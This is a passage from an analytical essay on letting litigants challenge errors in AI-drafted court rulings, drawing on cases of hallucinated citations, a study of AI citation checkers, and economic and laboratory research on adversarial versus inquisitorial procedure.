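The Technology and Construction Court (2026) says in its current guide that a good schedule is brief and that each party should support its entries with a statement of truth, a signed declaration that it believes they are true. The court also warns that a schedule may waste money by duplicating documents the parties have already written. This is less of a risk with an AI draft, because nobody has answered it yet, but parties could easily copy whole paragraphs of their earlier briefs into the table.

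### Evasions, and whether the forms narrow disputes

The simplest way to evade these rules is to deny everything. The Technology and Construction Court calls bare denials unacceptable unless the circumstances are exceptional, and requires defendants to state their own version of events. Lawyers can also use boilerplate objections to avoid answering at all. Rule 36 requires a party to state the grounds for an objection, but a lawyer can paste the same grounds under every request.

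Quibbles are harder to deal with because they look specific. A contractor might deny that it "received an email on 11 March" because its office opened the message on the 12th. In *Southern Railway v. Crosby*, a 1953 decision quoted in an American Bar Association practice article, the Fourth Circuit held that denying that a statement is accurate does not deny that it is essentially true. The court treated a denial hedged with a vague exception as an admission. This rule works if someone is willing to enforce it, but the judge must still rule on each quibble.

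Parties can also send too many requests for admission. Federal Rule 33 limits each party to 25 written questions to any other party, including subparts, but Rule 36 sets no limit on requests for admission, though some local rules do. The 1970 committee noted that a party facing an unduly burdensome number could ask the court for protection. A large number isn't necessarily abusive, and Audet and Fanady cite a large tax case in which the court allowed a substantial number of requests because the answers would authenticate documents and settle issues.

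A party using an AI model could produce 200 plausible flags in a few minutes. A fixed limit of, say, ten would keep the reviewer from being overwhelmed, but it would also prevent the party from flagging an eleventh error in a very bad draft. The court could instead let a party submit more flags as long as the earlier ones were mostly right.

The evidence that these devices narrow disputes comes mainly from lawyers and judges who use them. The American Bar Association article calls requests for admission "useful yet neglected" and says they reduce the time and cost of litigation. *The use of Scott Schedules in technology, engineering and construction litigation* (Manly, 2011) says the schedules satisfy all the aims of modern case management. The Irish judge Noonan was more guarded in a 2016 judgment that Decisis quotes. He said that it greatly helps the court when the parties agree on an item,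 because it then needs no ruling, but that a schedule's usefulness depends entirely on how frank the parties are. These are informed opinions, and none of them quantifies the effect. A court could measure it fairly easily by assigning some cases to a schedule at random and comparing how many items the judge had to decide in each group.

### Six sentences and three flags

Suppose that the subcontractor with the $60,000 claim for extra work does get to see the draft award. An AI system has written these six sentences:

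1. Clause 14 of the subcontract requires written notice of a claim within ten days of the order for extra work.
2. The contractor ordered the extra drainage work on 3 March, and the subcontractor emailed its notice on 21 March.
3. An email is not written notice, as the court of appeals held in *Harlow Drainage v. Dunmore Builders*.
4. On 5 March, the contractor's site manager told the subcontractor that it did not need to give notice.
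5. A contractor that tells a subcontractor not to give notice cannot later rely on the lack of it.
6. Because the subcontractor did not give valid notice, its claim fails.

The email is dated 11 March, the eighth day after the order. *Harlow Drainage* does not exist. The last sentence contradicts the two before it, since the draft has just found that the contractor cannot rely on the lack of notice. The subcontractor submits three flags.

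| Flag | Passage | Type of error | Correct statement | Source | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentence 2, "21 March" | Fact | The subcontractor emailed its notice on 11 March, within the ten days. | Exhibit 7, date line of the email | With flag 2, the notice was valid. |
| 2 | Sentence 3, the cited case | Citation | No such decision exists. The subcontract says that "written" includes email. | Search of the court's decisions; exhibit 1, clause 2 | With flag 1, the notice was valid. |
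| 3 | Sentence 6, "its claim fails" | Reasoning | The claim does not fail for lack of notice, because the contractor cannot rely on it. | Sentences 4 and 5 of the draft | On its own, removes the only reason for rejecting the claim. |

The contractor then answers each flag as it would answer a request for admission. It admits that the date is wrong. It also admits that the case does not exist, but says that clause 2 covers only emails to its head office and that this one went to the site. It denies the flag on reasoning because, it says, the site manager had no authority to excuse anyone from giving notice. The reviewer can correct the date and delete the case at once, and has two questions left to decide.

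The last column shows a danger in ruling on flags one at a time. Correcting only the date leaves a notice that arrived in time but, according to sentence 3, was not in writing. Removing only the false case leaves a written notice that arrived eight days late. Neither correction changes the result by itself, but together they remove the draft's only reason for rejecting the claim. Federal Rule 61 requires courts to disregard errors that do not affect a party's substantial rights, and a reviewer who applied that test to each flag separately would dismiss both as harmless. A challenge form should therefore let a party say which flags belong together.

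A court could make errors easier to flag by instructing the AI system to number its statements and put one fact in each. Sentence 2 contains two facts, the date of the order and the date of the email, which would be two requests under Rule 36. The court could also give the parties the source links that Learned Hand's tool already gives judges.

### Errors that do not fit the form

The reviewer can confirm that *Harlow Drainage* is missing without knowing anything about drainage, notice or the subcontract. The source for the reasoning flag is the draft itself. To rule on that flag, the reviewer has to read three sentences together, decide whether the last one follows, and then address the contractor's argument about the site manager's authority. That argument may be right, in which case the draft's conclusion could still be correct, but for different reasons.

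Splitting a draft into single statements can hide this kind of error. Both parties might accept that the site manager spoke to the subcontractor and also accept the legal rule in sentence 5. If the form only asked them to admit or deny each sentence, their disagreement would appear as a denial of sentence 6, with no explanation of what was wrong with it. The form needs a place for the party to name the conflicting sentences.

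English family courts met a similar problem when they used Scott schedules for allegations of domestic abuse, with a row for each incident. In *Re H-N*, a 2021 Court of Appeal case, lawyers on all sides criticised this practice because a list of separate incidents can hide a pattern of controlling behaviour. Each incident may look minor on its own, even when the combined effect is harmful.

Legal conclusions are also hard to phrase so that the other side can simply admit them. Findley's *Sometimes Yes, Sometimes No* describes a woman who sued a police officer for breaking her arm while handcuffing her. She had not answered his request that she admit he "used reasonable force", and he argued that this settled the case. The federal judge refused to treat the case as settled, because whether the force was reasonable was the question the court had to decide.

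Indiana's state courts do allow requests about legal conclusions, but Findley shows that an admission may not settle the question. A father parking his car accidentally pinned his son against another vehicle. State law barred the son's claim if the son had been "in or upon" the car, and the father admitted that his son had been neither. The judges still disagreed about what the words meant and what the father had admitted. The son won by two votes to one in the court of appeals and three to two in the state supreme court.

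Errors of omission are harder still to challenge, because there is no passage to flag. If the draft had left out sentences 4 and 5, the subcontractor would notice that its argument about the site manager was missing, just as the warehouse worker would notice the missing doctor's note. At best, it could cite the page of its filing where it made the argument, identify the conclusion that the argument would change, and say that the draft does not address the argument. The reviewer would then have to consider the argument with no draft analysis to correct.

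A list of issues would help the parties spot omissions in a draft. The Technology and Construction Court asks the claimant to circulate a short, neutral list of the key issues early in a case, starting with what the parties agree on, and it may penalise parties who argue unnecessarily over the wording. If both sides had settled such a list before the AI system wrote its draft, the system could be required to answer every item, and the subcontractor could flag any it left unanswered. But the list can contain only what somebody thought to raise, so it would not reveal that the draft had missed a controlling precedent that neither side had found.

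## Which errors parties have caught in AI-assisted rulings, and which they have missed

No court appears to have published results from asking parties to check an AI draft. The closest evidence comes from cases in which judges issued rulings or lawyers filed briefs containing AI errors, and the other side sometimes noticed.

### Two rulings withdrawn on the same day

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal district judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. On 22 July, a lawyer for the company wrote to him about errors in the opinion. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists them. Neals had cited three decisions as support for letting the suit continue, but in all three the judge had dismissed the case. He said that one of them, about Verizon,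 had drawn an inference from internal emails, but that decision never discusses internal emails. The opinion also attributed five quotations to decisions that do not contain them, and two more to CorMedix and its chief executive, though nobody had alleged that they said any such thing.

Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary order on 20 July that blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. The state's lawyers reported errors two days later. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that one of them was the Mississippi Library Association. The order also attributed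 four phrases to the law that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist. It stated, with no evidence, that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes.

Both judges withdrew their rulings on 23 July, the day after the litigants wrote. They gave their explanations in October, after Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked what had happened. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against a chambers policy that he had until then communicated only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to synthesise information from the court's docket. Each judge said that the published text was an early draft that had not gone through his usual levels of review, including citation checks. Neals has since put his ban on AI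 into writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case.

If these accounts are right, the two cases were close to an unplanned test of party challenge. In each, the parties received an AI-assisted draft that had skipped the court's checks, and the losing side found many errors. Both losing sides were well represented, one by a large law firm and the other by the state attorney general's office. They had no special deadline for reporting errors, and took 22 days and two days to do so. Under California's tentative ruling procedure, they might have had an hour to decide whether to object.

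CorMedix's lawyer said that the company did not want Neals to reconsider the decision, and on 19 August Neals issued a new opinion, again refusing to dismiss the suit. A reviewer who considered only flags that might change the outcome would have ignored the letter. But errors that make no difference to the parties can still mislead other people. The plaintiffs in another shareholder suit had already cited the faulty opinion, and they agreed to withdraw the citation after opposing lawyers pointed out some of the errors.

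Both judges also removed the original ruling from public view, so that nobody would rely on it. Grassley (2025) complained that Neals's new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals replied that a footnote did, but it says only that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft. Wingate called his errors "clerical" and refused the state's request to restore the first order to the docket. The appeal court later said it was lucky that the state had attached a copy to a motion. A court that wants to know how well parties find errors needs to keep the faulty drafts and a list of what was wrong with them.

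Wingate's replacement order still cited a Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist. Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025, but it's unclear whether the state had. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists four kinds of error that the state reported, none of them a non-existent case. But Mississippi Today's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* includes one among the errors that led the attorney general's office to act. Either the state's lawyers, who were looking for mistakes, missed one that a database search would have exposed, or they flagged it and the judge failed to correct it.

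The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, ruled on the case on 22 October 2026, fifteen months after the state first reported errors. It vacated the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued after the temporary order and reassigned the case to another judge. The main opinion, which two of the three judges joined in full, cited the fabrications, the non-existent case and what it called misreadings of Supreme Court precedent.

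### Orders that lawyers draft and judges sign

Judges in many state courts commonly rely on one side's lawyer to draft an order, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) explains. A judge who signs such an order is in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI draft, because the judge is approving a finished text that the opposing party may not have read carefully.

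In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, saying that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice of the case by publication. The trial judge refused, signing an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently written and that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's response to her petition had already cited both cases, according to the Court of Appeals of Georgia (2025), so the wife's lawyer and the judge each had a chance to look them up before the judge signed.

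On appeal, the wife pointed out the two false citations, and the appeal court vacated the order and directed the trial court to hold a new hearing. She had not supplied a transcript of the first hearing, and without one, a Georgia appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge ruled correctly. The court held that the false citations rebutted that presumption. The defect was visible in the order itself, without the transcript.

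The husband's lawyer never answered the point about the two cases. She filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were fictitious or irrelevant, and the court imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500. In a procedure like requests for admission, she would have had to admit or deny that the two cases existed.

In May 2026, in *Payne v. State*, Georgia's supreme court sanctioned a lawyer whose draft order cited hallucinated cases, and it told the trial court to issue a new order without them. A month later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, the state's court of appeals criticised another order drafted by a lawyer, whose errors the trial judge had not noticed. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) reports that the order cited at least one hallucinated case, misquoted other cases, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination and ignored binding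 Georgia precedent.

In a California case, Torres Campos sued his former partner for shared custody of their dog, and her lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing his request. His own lawyer replied without questioning the cases, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the trial court adopted it. When Torres Campos appealed, the appeal court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on the cases but held that he had forfeited the argument, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. He had good reason to object because the fake cases hurt him, but his lawyer apparently assumed that they were real.

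### Opponents who did not check

There is more evidence about AI-assisted briefs than about AI-assisted rulings. An opponent reading such a brief has a similar task to a party reading an AI-drafted ruling, although nobody has specifically asked the opponent to look for errors.

Some opponents find fabricated cases. In a New York foreclosure appeal that NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes, the plaintiff's lawyer discovered that six cases cited in the defendant's opening brief did not exist. The defendant called them citation or formatting errors and went on to cite more nonexistent cases, 23 in total.

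In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which a California appeal court decided in September 2025, the opponents missed almost all the errors in the other side's briefs. The court discovered that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and that the reply brief contained many more false citations (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). The lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his writing. He then ran the brief through three other AI systems, which also missed the fabrications (Mixon, *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*).

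The court fined him $10,000. It also found the appeal frivolous, but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees. The opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the false citations, and seem to have learned of them only when the court ordered him to explain them. They may have thought the appeal too weak to need a close reading. If so, the same could happen with an AI-drafted ruling, because a party that expects to win, or has just won, has little reason to pay a lawyer to look up every case.

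UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes another New York appeal, in which the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief while preparing for oral argument. Ten other citations misrepresented the law. One judge asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised any of this. A Minneapolis court went further in *Nuvola v. Wright* in November 2025, saying that lawyers must do a basic check of the other side's citations and that a court should not be "the last line of defense". It decided not to sanction the lawyer who had missed the false cases, because he had cited none himself.

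Lawyers disagree about how far that obligation goes. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". In the past, he said, lawyers might have looked up an opponent's citation only if it seemed questionable, though judges now expect more. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, says that reading the cases an opponent relies on is part of representing a client properly. Both views suggest that the misses in *Noland* and *Nuvola* partly reflect an old habit of trusting citations. Parties might catch more errors if they were told that AI wrote a draft and asked to check it, but these cases can't show how many more.

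### Who notices first

Opponents often point out fake cases, and judges sometimes discover them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. There appears to be no published count of how often each happens. Stanford CIS analyzed 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which lawyers' filings contained suspected or proven AI errors. The analysis includes cases where opposing counsel identified the problem and cases where the court did, but does not separate the two.

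Charlotin's public tracker of such cases records the court, who filed the document, what was false and how the court responded. It has no separate entry for who first noticed the error, although some of its case summaries include this. Reading the summaries and the underlying decisions could therefore give a rough count of who caught the errors, but it would be incomplete because judges do not always explain how a false citation was discovered.

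A complete count of detected errors would still not show what share of errors gets caught, because court records don't include the errors that everyone missed. They also leave out errors that one side corrects after an opponent points them out privately. When a defendant never responds, as in many debt cases, there is no opponent to notice errors.

The same problem makes it hard to know who commits the errors. In the Stanford analysis, 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may misuse AI more, or large firms may catch more of their own mistakes before filing. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) cites an April 2026 count of 1,345 incidents involving 509 lawyers, 803 self-represented litigants and only 16 judges. The low number of judges might mean that they rarely issue false citations. It might also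 mean that lawyers rarely look up a judge's citations, or hesitate to accuse the person deciding their case.

### Finding errors of each kind

*Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study, tested whether five AI models could find citation errors in legal writing. It used 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before language models were in common use, and planted errors in half of them so that the number to find was known. The planted errors were invented cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, quotations with a word or two replaced, and altered statements of what a court had decided. The study also included 300 AI-written statements about court decisions, most of them wrong.

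The best result came from GPT-5, a 2025 model, which caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search legal databases. It reliably detected nonexistent cases and names that did not match the citation. It caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

The checker also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, was 55%. Given the catch rate, this implies that only about 41% of its flags were right. That share would probably be lower for a draft with fewer errors to find. Newer models may do better, but a party that forwarded every warning from a checker like this one would waste much of the reviewer's time.

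Invented authorities are the easiest errors to prove. The lawyers in the dog custody case could have searched for two citations and found nothing. Most of the errors in Wingate's order were also easy to prove, because the state's lawyers knew whom the plaintiffs had named in the lawsuit and could compare the alleged quotations with the text of the law. In both cases, catching the errors depended much more on checking than on legal knowledge.

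Catching a misread decision takes more skill, though how much varies widely. A lawyer can find out whether a judge dismissed a case or let it go ahead by reading the end of the opinion, but needs to understand securities law to decide whether the case supports a general claim about what executives must have known. CorMedix had lawyers who specialised in such disputes or could consult colleagues who did, whereas a small business or self-represented party might see a real case name and stop checking.

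AI models have also begun to cite less familiar cases. In the Princeton tests, GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, which had a median of more than 500 citations. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. A lawyer who would immediately notice a false description of a famous decision may have to read all of an obscure one to catch a similar error.

All of these checks can miss faulty reasoning. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished filings whose citations are real but whose arguments show no sign that a lawyer engaged with the evidence or the research. A party can flag this only by working through the argument, as the subcontractor did with its draft award.

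Omissions are the hardest errors to find. *From Process to Evidence* argues that reviewing a document cannot reveal what is missing, even in principle, and that the only remedy is to redo the work. Its example is a New York judge's complaint that AI-generated filings omit controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts. In *Henry County Schools*, a citation check could have exposed the hallucinated case and the misquotations, but the order would still have omitted binding precedent.

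That is too strong for a party like the warehouse worker, who would know that her doctor's note was missing. Software could help by comparing the exhibits and authorities in a party's brief with those in the draft. The party would then have to judge whether each missing item matters, since a good ruling need not mention everything. Researchers could test how well this works by removing a precedent or an argument from a finished ruling and giving the ruling to the lawyers who argued the case. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *From Process to Evidence* notes that existing studies of legal AI count how often particular tools fail, but do not measure how likely anyone is to notice the failures.

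## When opposed parties bring out the truth: theory and laboratory experiments

CorMedix's lawyers found several errors in a ruling against their client, but the lawyer in the dog custody case copied his opponent's fake citations into a proposed order. Economists and psychologists have studied the more general question of when people who only want to win will inform a decision-maker better than a neutral investigator would. Most of their work compares two kinds of procedure. In an adversarial procedure, typical of English-speaking countries, the parties gather and present the evidence and the judge decides between them. In an inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe, the judge takes an active part in the investigation. Structured party challenge is mostly adversarial, because the reviewer examines the problems that the parties flag.

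### Two opponents who know the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot fake one. The argument for this belief is simplest if each party also knows all the facts and whatever hurts one party helps the other.

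Suppose a contractor owes its subcontractor $100 for each hour of extra work, and an AI draft says the work took 300 hours. Both companies have the signed timesheets. If the timesheets add up to 340 hours, the draft costs the subcontractor $4,000, so the subcontractor flags the figure and attaches the timesheets. If they add up to 260, the draft costs the contractor $4,000, so the contractor does the same. If neither company flags the figure, it must be right. The reviewer can rely on this without knowing anything about the work or guessing at anyone's motives.

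A reviewer who hears from only one party has to be more suspicious. If the contractor never responds, the subcontractor will correct a figure that is too low and keep quiet about one that is too high. The reviewer could refuse to count any hour the subcontractor doesn't prove. A subcontractor that worked 260 hours would then have to produce its timesheets to get anything. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that competition between parties may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is this sophisticated and knows enough about the facts and about what the party wants. Competition alone is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker can need less knowledge and sophistication.

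An AI draft meets some of these conditions. A party can prove that a date is wrong or a case is invented, though it can't prove with an exhibit that a site manager had authority to excuse a late notice. In a dispute over money, the parties' interests are directly opposed. The weakness is that a party may not know whether the draft is right. The subcontractor knows its own hours, but it doesn't know whether a cited case exists until someone looks it up, so its silence about the case is much weaker evidence that the draft is correct than its silence about the hours.

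Each party also needs to be able to expose the facts that hurt its opponent. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which competition leaves people knowing less. Two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think it more likely than not to work well. If neither company reveals how well its drug works, each sells to 25% of customers. If both do, each sells to 34%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because most customers learn that the first drug won't work well for them and many of them buy the other. Both companies therefore stay silent.

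The outcome changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each then gains by exposing flaws in the other's drug, and customers can learn the truth about both. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition cannot reduce the information revealed if each party alone could reveal as much as all of them together. For an AI draft, this means giving both sides the full draft and record. If only the employer has the attendance log, the worker cannot show that the draft misstates it.

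Their model also assumes that neither side can drown out the other with useless messages, which a party with an AI model could easily do. Wagner (2010) describes this problem in US regulation, where the law gives interested parties an incentive to supply too much information, and they can dominate an agency's decisions by doing so.

### When one side knows more

Real parties sometimes lack evidence, and a decision-maker can't easily tell whether a party has none or is hiding it. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared the two procedures, assuming that an arbitrator who investigates is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better because it lets the arbitrator put the burden of proof where it is most informative.

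An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose that attendance records are equally likely to show that a dismissed worker gave notice or that she didn't. The employer can get the records 90% of the time and the worker 30% of the time, and both produce them only if they help their own case. In 35% of all cases, the records favour the worker but she can't get them. In another 5%, they favour the employer but it can't get them. So if nobody produces the records, they probably favour the worker, and an arbitrator who then rules for her will be wrong in only 5% of all cases. A neutral investigator who finds the records 60% of the time, the average for the two parties, learns nothing from an unsuccessful search. The investigator therefore has to guess in 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, an error rate of 20%.

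Party challenge instead puts the burden on whichever party the draft hurts, because an unflagged passage stands. If the draft wrongly says that the worker gave no notice, the employer need not produce its records, and the worker has to try to prove the mistake without them. To get the advantage that Shin identified, the reviewer would have to let the worker question the passage and then require the employer to produce the records that support it.

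### When checking costs money

The models so far assume the parties already have their information, but checking a draft takes work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers how to pay people to gather information when nobody can observe their effort and their pay can depend only on the final decision. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, two advocates with opposed interests either produce more information than one unbiased investigator or cost less.

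Suppose a court pays a clerk a bonus whenever the clerk's checking changes an award. The clerk finds one error that cost the subcontractor $10,000 and another that cost the contractor $10,000. Correcting both leaves the award unchanged, so the clerk gets no bonus, but could earn one by hiding either error. Each party gains $10,000 from finding the error that hurt it, whatever the other side finds.

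The court doesn't have to pay litigants to argue their cases, but they will search for evidence only as far as the stakes justify and their money allows. It makes no sense to hire a lawyer for three hours to recover $300. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains found that an adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, each person's wealth is the main limit on that spending, which can produce large inequalities.

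Money can also help the wrong side win. *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) models a trial as a contest in which the party with the weaker case wins only by outspending its opponent by more than a set margin. A larger margin represents a judge who gives more weight to their own investigation. If the damages are 100 and the margin is θ, the parties spend an average of 100 − θ in total. With no margin, they spend 100 and the rightful party wins only half the time. The paper's formulas imply that the rightful party wins 58% of the time with a margin of 40 and 82% with a margin of 80. In a laboratory version of the contest, participants spent less under the more inquisitorial rule, and defendants who had taken care to avoid harm won more often.

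For flags, the reviewer's own check serves as the margin. *Harlow Drainage* does not exist, and no amount of spending can change that, so the party who is right on that flag cannot be beaten. On a flag about the site manager's authority, a better-funded lawyer may well decide the outcome.

### Selective evidence and the right to reply

Parties choose which errors to flag, and a naive reviewer may treat the flagged errors as a fair sample. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that makes this mistake and also starts out biased. They found that this jury still reaches the decision a fully informed jury would, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence.

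Selective reports can balance out. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 75% of the time, and jurors must estimate that rate from what two parties tell them. Each party flips the coin 12 times in private. One reports only its nine heads and the other only its three tails, so jurors who naively add up the reports get nine heads out of 12, which is correct. But if the second party has the resources for 36 flips, it will report about nine tails, and the coin will look fair. If it lacks the resources for any, the jurors will hear only about heads.

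A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by ruling on each flag separately. Naivety is more dangerous when the reviewer draws conclusions about the draft as a whole. In the earlier example of 100 discovery rulings, the draft's errors hurt both sides equally, but the company found far more of the errors that hurt it. A naive reviewer might conclude that the draft was biased against the company.

Estimating an amount raises a related difficulty, because each party will offer the figure that suits it best. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared a decision based on the most favourable evidence from each side with one based on a neutral investigator's average. Neither was always better, because the parties have better information but the investigator has no side. If a flag concerns the reasonable price of extra drainage work, the reviewer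 may therefore want an independent estimate as well as one from each party.

The party that benefits from a passage should also be able to defend it. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models parties who may hold back evidence and opponents who try to show that they did. Cross-examination exposes some dishonest witnesses but makes some honest ones look dishonest. If the witness's side has no right of reply, cross-examination shifts the risk of error from one side to the other but doesn't reduce it. It also makes gathering evidence less worthwhile, so decisions get worse on average. If the witness's own lawyer can ask further questions, the decision-maker makes fewer mistakes with the evidence available, although the parties still have less reason to gather evidence.

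A flag carries a risk similar to that of cross-examination if the reviewer rules on it without hearing the other side's reply.

The order in which parties speak can matter too. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) recommends consulting people with opposed interests in public, one after the other. In its model, this is the simplest arrangement that is both efficient and resistant to collusion. But Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties take turns, one may withhold a helpful fact for fear of what the other will reveal in response. So a court could collect both sides' flags by the same deadline, before either sees the other's, and then have each side answer in public.

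### Law students who bought evidence

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisan lawyers find more facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in an invented case about a man who stabbed a friend with a piece of glass after the friend knocked him down. The only question was whether the stabbing was in self-defence.

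Each student had five chances to buy facts with points that they believed would affect their pay, and each extra fact cost more than the last. Half the students were told to win for a client, with some of their pay depending on the verdict. The others had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought would favour that student's side. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

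The partisans bought significantly more facts than the neutral students only when 75% of what they found went against them, an average of 26 compared with about 20. They passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, while the neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found.

The researchers then paired students to see what a judge would have received from both sides. All types of pairs presented roughly the same number of different facts, 18 to 20, but the balance of those facts depended on who presented them, as the table shows. For pairs with one partisan, the percentages refer to the partisan's side.

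| Who presents the evidence | 25% of facts found favour one side | 50% favour it | 75% favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral students | 25% of facts presented | 50% | 75% |
| Two partisans | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| One partisan and one neutral student | 33% | 60% | 88% |

With two partisans, the weaker side searched more, which made the case look closer than the evidence they had found suggested. That is a useful correction if the first facts to turn up were unrepresentative, but it understates a case that really is strong. The experiment ended when the students had chosen their facts, so it can't show which arrangement would have led to better decisions.

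A party reading a draft that goes against it is much like a partisan who has bought mostly bad facts, and will probably check hardest. The losing sides in the New Jersey and Mississippi cases fit this pattern. The winner may stop checking early and miss errors that cost it money, such as an award of $50,000 that should have been $60,000. The last row of the table applies where one motivated party faces an official who is supposed to be neutral. Even if the official flags errors in both directions, the combined flags will lean towards the motivated party.

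A related experiment, published by the same research group in 1972, found that decision-makers relied less on their initial bias when two people presented the opposing facts than when one person presented everything, according to Guerra and colleagues. This offers some support for the idea that flags can reduce a draft's influence on the reviewer, although a full written ruling may create a stronger first impression than the experiment did.

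### Mr. Right and Mr. Wrong

Whether opponents reveal a hidden fact may depend on whether the person it would help has any idea it exists. Block and colleagues tested this in 2000 with a referee and two parties, a "Mr. Right" who deserved to win and a "Mr. Wrong" who did not. Guerra and colleagues describe an adversarial version, in which the parties controlled the investigation and the referee stayed passive until the decision, and an inquisitorial version, in which the referee controlled the investigation and the parties were only witnesses.

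When only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that would discredit him, the inquisitorial version revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. The adversarial version did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding.

Disclosing a draft gives the parties many such clues. If the draft wrongly says that a worker missed six shifts, she can tell that something is wrong without having seen the attendance log, and can ask the employer to produce it. But if the employer withheld a supervisor's note excusing her, the draft won't mention the note and she has no such clue. A reviewer who can ask the employer for all the notes about her absences has a better chance of finding it than one who only rules on flags.

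Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, used data from the same project to study disputes in which the decisive facts never came out. The adversarial referees were less accurate there than the inquisitorial ones, contrary to Shin's prediction. They also tended to divide the stake equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's model predicts. Perhaps people reason from silence less skilfully than the arbitrator in Shin's model. A reviewer of an AI draft might likewise award $30,000 on the $60,000 claim because neither side had proved whether the notice was valid. That award is certain to be wrong if the subcontractor is entitled to everything or nothing.

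Competition has worked better in other experiments. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which Boudreau and McCubbins set two expert witnesses against each other. Both experts told the truth more often, and the people relying on them made better decisions. Guerra and colleagues knew of only four earlier experimental studies that compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures, and nobody appears to have run such a comparison on real cases. A court testing AI drafts could run one by randomly assigning drafts to either the parties or a neutral checker, with the same known errors planted in both groups.

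### Errors that harm only outsiders

Milgrom and Roberts's argument works only if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Some errors harm none of the parties. Suppose two landowners dispute who should pay for a shared drain. The draft divides the cost correctly but misreads a survey and puts the outlet where it will flood another neighbour's field. Neither owner loses anything by leaving the error alone.

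Both parties may benefit from an error. If a draft decision gives the wrong date for an accident, and that date falls within the coverage period of an insurer that isn't a party to the case, the insurer pays the injured person and the person who caused the injury doesn't have to. They share an interest in keeping the wrong date, even though their interests are opposed on who was at fault.

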